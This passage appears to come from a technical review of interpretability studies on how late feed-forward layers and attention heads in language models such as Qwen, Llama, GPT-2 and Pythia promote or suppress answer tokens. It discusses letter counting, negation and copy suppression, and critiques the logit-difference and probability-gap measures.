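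The models nonetheless encode the count. A linear classifier could predict it from the residual stream at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer.

Datta and colleagues then projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary before and after each late component, using about 100 prompts that the models had got wrong. They measured the probability of the model's eventual answer minus the probability of the correct one.

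| Component | Widening of the gap in Qwen2.5-3B | In Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last feed-forward layer | about 4 points | negligible |
| Last attention layer | about 9 points | about 0.2 points |
| Last feed-forward layer | about 8 points | about 7.5 points |

They call these components suppressors of the correct answer and find similar patterns in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in instruction-tuned versions.

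The last feed-forward layer works against the correct answer on these prompts, but it may not lower that answer's logit. Suppose the correct answer is "2". The layer could lower the logit of "2" by 3, or raise the logits of both "1" and "3" by 3. The logit difference, which compares "2" with the average of its two main rivals, falls by 3 in both cases. If the three digits hold nearly all the probability, their probabilities are also nearly the same in both cases, so the probability gap can't distinguish the two cases either.

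The gap can also mislead when other tokens hold much of the probability. Suppose "1" has a probability of 2% and "2" has 1%, and a layer multiplies every digit's probability by 30, giving them 60% and 30%. The gap has grown from 1 point to 30, but the ratio between the correct answer and its rival hasn't changed, and both are 30 times as likely as before.

The choice of prompts also matters. Using only wrong answers guarantees a positive gap at the output between the model's answer and the correct one, because the model's answer is by definition the most likely token. Some part of the model must produce that gap. A layer that always raises "1" would work against the correct answer when the count is 2 or 3, but would help when the count is 1. Such a layer would fit Qwen's behaviour, and Datta and colleagues themselves describe the final layer as amplifying a default answer.

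Their other experiments don't settle the question. The classifiers show that the count is present in the stream, but not that anything turns it into support for the right digit. If little such support reaches the end of the prompt, the last layer has little to suppress, and a default answer can win with little competition. The patching experiments use the logit difference, which has the same ambiguity. They also include only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the clean prompt, so they examine quite different cases from the projections. The projections give a logit for each digit. Subtracting the average token's logit from those of "1" and "2" before and after the last layer would answer the question directly.

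*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) studies a related task, counting repeated tokens, and distinguishes a feed-forward layer that writes the wrong digit from one that erases the earlier digit. In all three models, a feed-forward layer 85% to 93% of the way through the network wrote the wrong answer. Removing such a layer moved the output towards the correct count but never produced it, and for longer sequences the model gave a different wrong answer. In this task, a late feed-forward layer therefore promotes a competitor, but it isn't the only obstacle to the right answer.

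### Which differences between the cases are real?

| Task | Feed-forward layers involved | Measure | Can it separate raising one answer from lowering the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | All, summed at the last position | Centred logits | Yes |
| Lists of answers | Middle to late | Each answer's logit | Mostly |
| Negation | About 17 to 25 of 32 | Logit difference, readable tokens | No |
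| Short-term or long-term | 27, 28 and 31 for the right answer, 35 against (numbered 0 to 35) | Logit difference, log probabilities | Only if neither answer is near certainty |
| Letter counting | Last two | Probability gap, logit difference | No |

The sharpest apparent contrast is between the short-term/long-term task, where most of the influential feed-forward layers favour the right answer, and letter counting, where they oppose it. Much of it comes from the choice of prompts. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept only pairs that the model classified correctly, while Datta and colleagues' projections covered only prompts it answered wrongly. Components that favour whatever answer the model ends up giving will look helpful in the first sample and harmful in the second, even if they work the same way in both.

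The difference in depth is more likely to be real. In the short-term/long-term task, layers 27, 28 and 31 favour the right answer and layer 35 opposes it in the same model and on the same prompts, so the selection of prompts can't explain the contrast. But the last layers of the Qwen and Llama counting models may not act the same way as layer 35. Those layers favour the model's eventual answer in the wrong answers that Datta and colleagues examined, while layer 35 works against its own model's eventual answer.

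Whether feed-forward layers promote or suppress tokens also depends on the task. When a question asks for a country, raising all countries helps, and attention can choose among them. In a list, the model has to stop favouring an answer that was right a moment ago, and the feed-forward layers lower that answer's logit. Of the five tasks, only this one has clear evidence that feed-forward layers suppress a particular competitor. Negation could work by suppressing the negated answer or by raising suitable alternatives, and the published measurements don't show which contributes more in the feed-forward layers.

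### Attention heads that suppress named tokens

Attention heads are the best-documented suppressors of particular tokens. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined one in the 12-layer GPT-2, head 7 in layer 10, which lowers the logits of tokens it attends to. In 78.24% of cases where the head attended strongly to an earlier token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. This is direct evidence of suppression because it compares the token's score with those of all other tokens. A head can suppress a specific word in a particular text because, unlike a feed-forward layer, it can attend to that word.

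Dahiya and Blondin found that a head of this kind develops later than the heads that copy names. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily rank "John" above "Mary" in the sentence about the drink. At the worst point, after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M ranked the correct name higher only 31.7% of the time. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active, but the head that would later suppress it put less than 1% of its attention on that name. The model recovered soon afterwards, as that head's suppression grew. Transplanting the mature head's parameters into the early model produced 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement in logit difference, depending on model size.

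They also used a third name that doesn't appear in the prompt. Their three-name margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the higher of the logits of "John" and the unrelated name. Lowering "John" improves this margin only until the unrelated name has the higher logit. When they replaced the outputs of the copying heads with averages, the two-name difference clearly improved in all four models tested, but the three-name margin clearly improved in only two. The three-name margin still doesn't fully separate the mechanisms. Comparing "Mary" and "John" each with the unrelated name would show which had moved.
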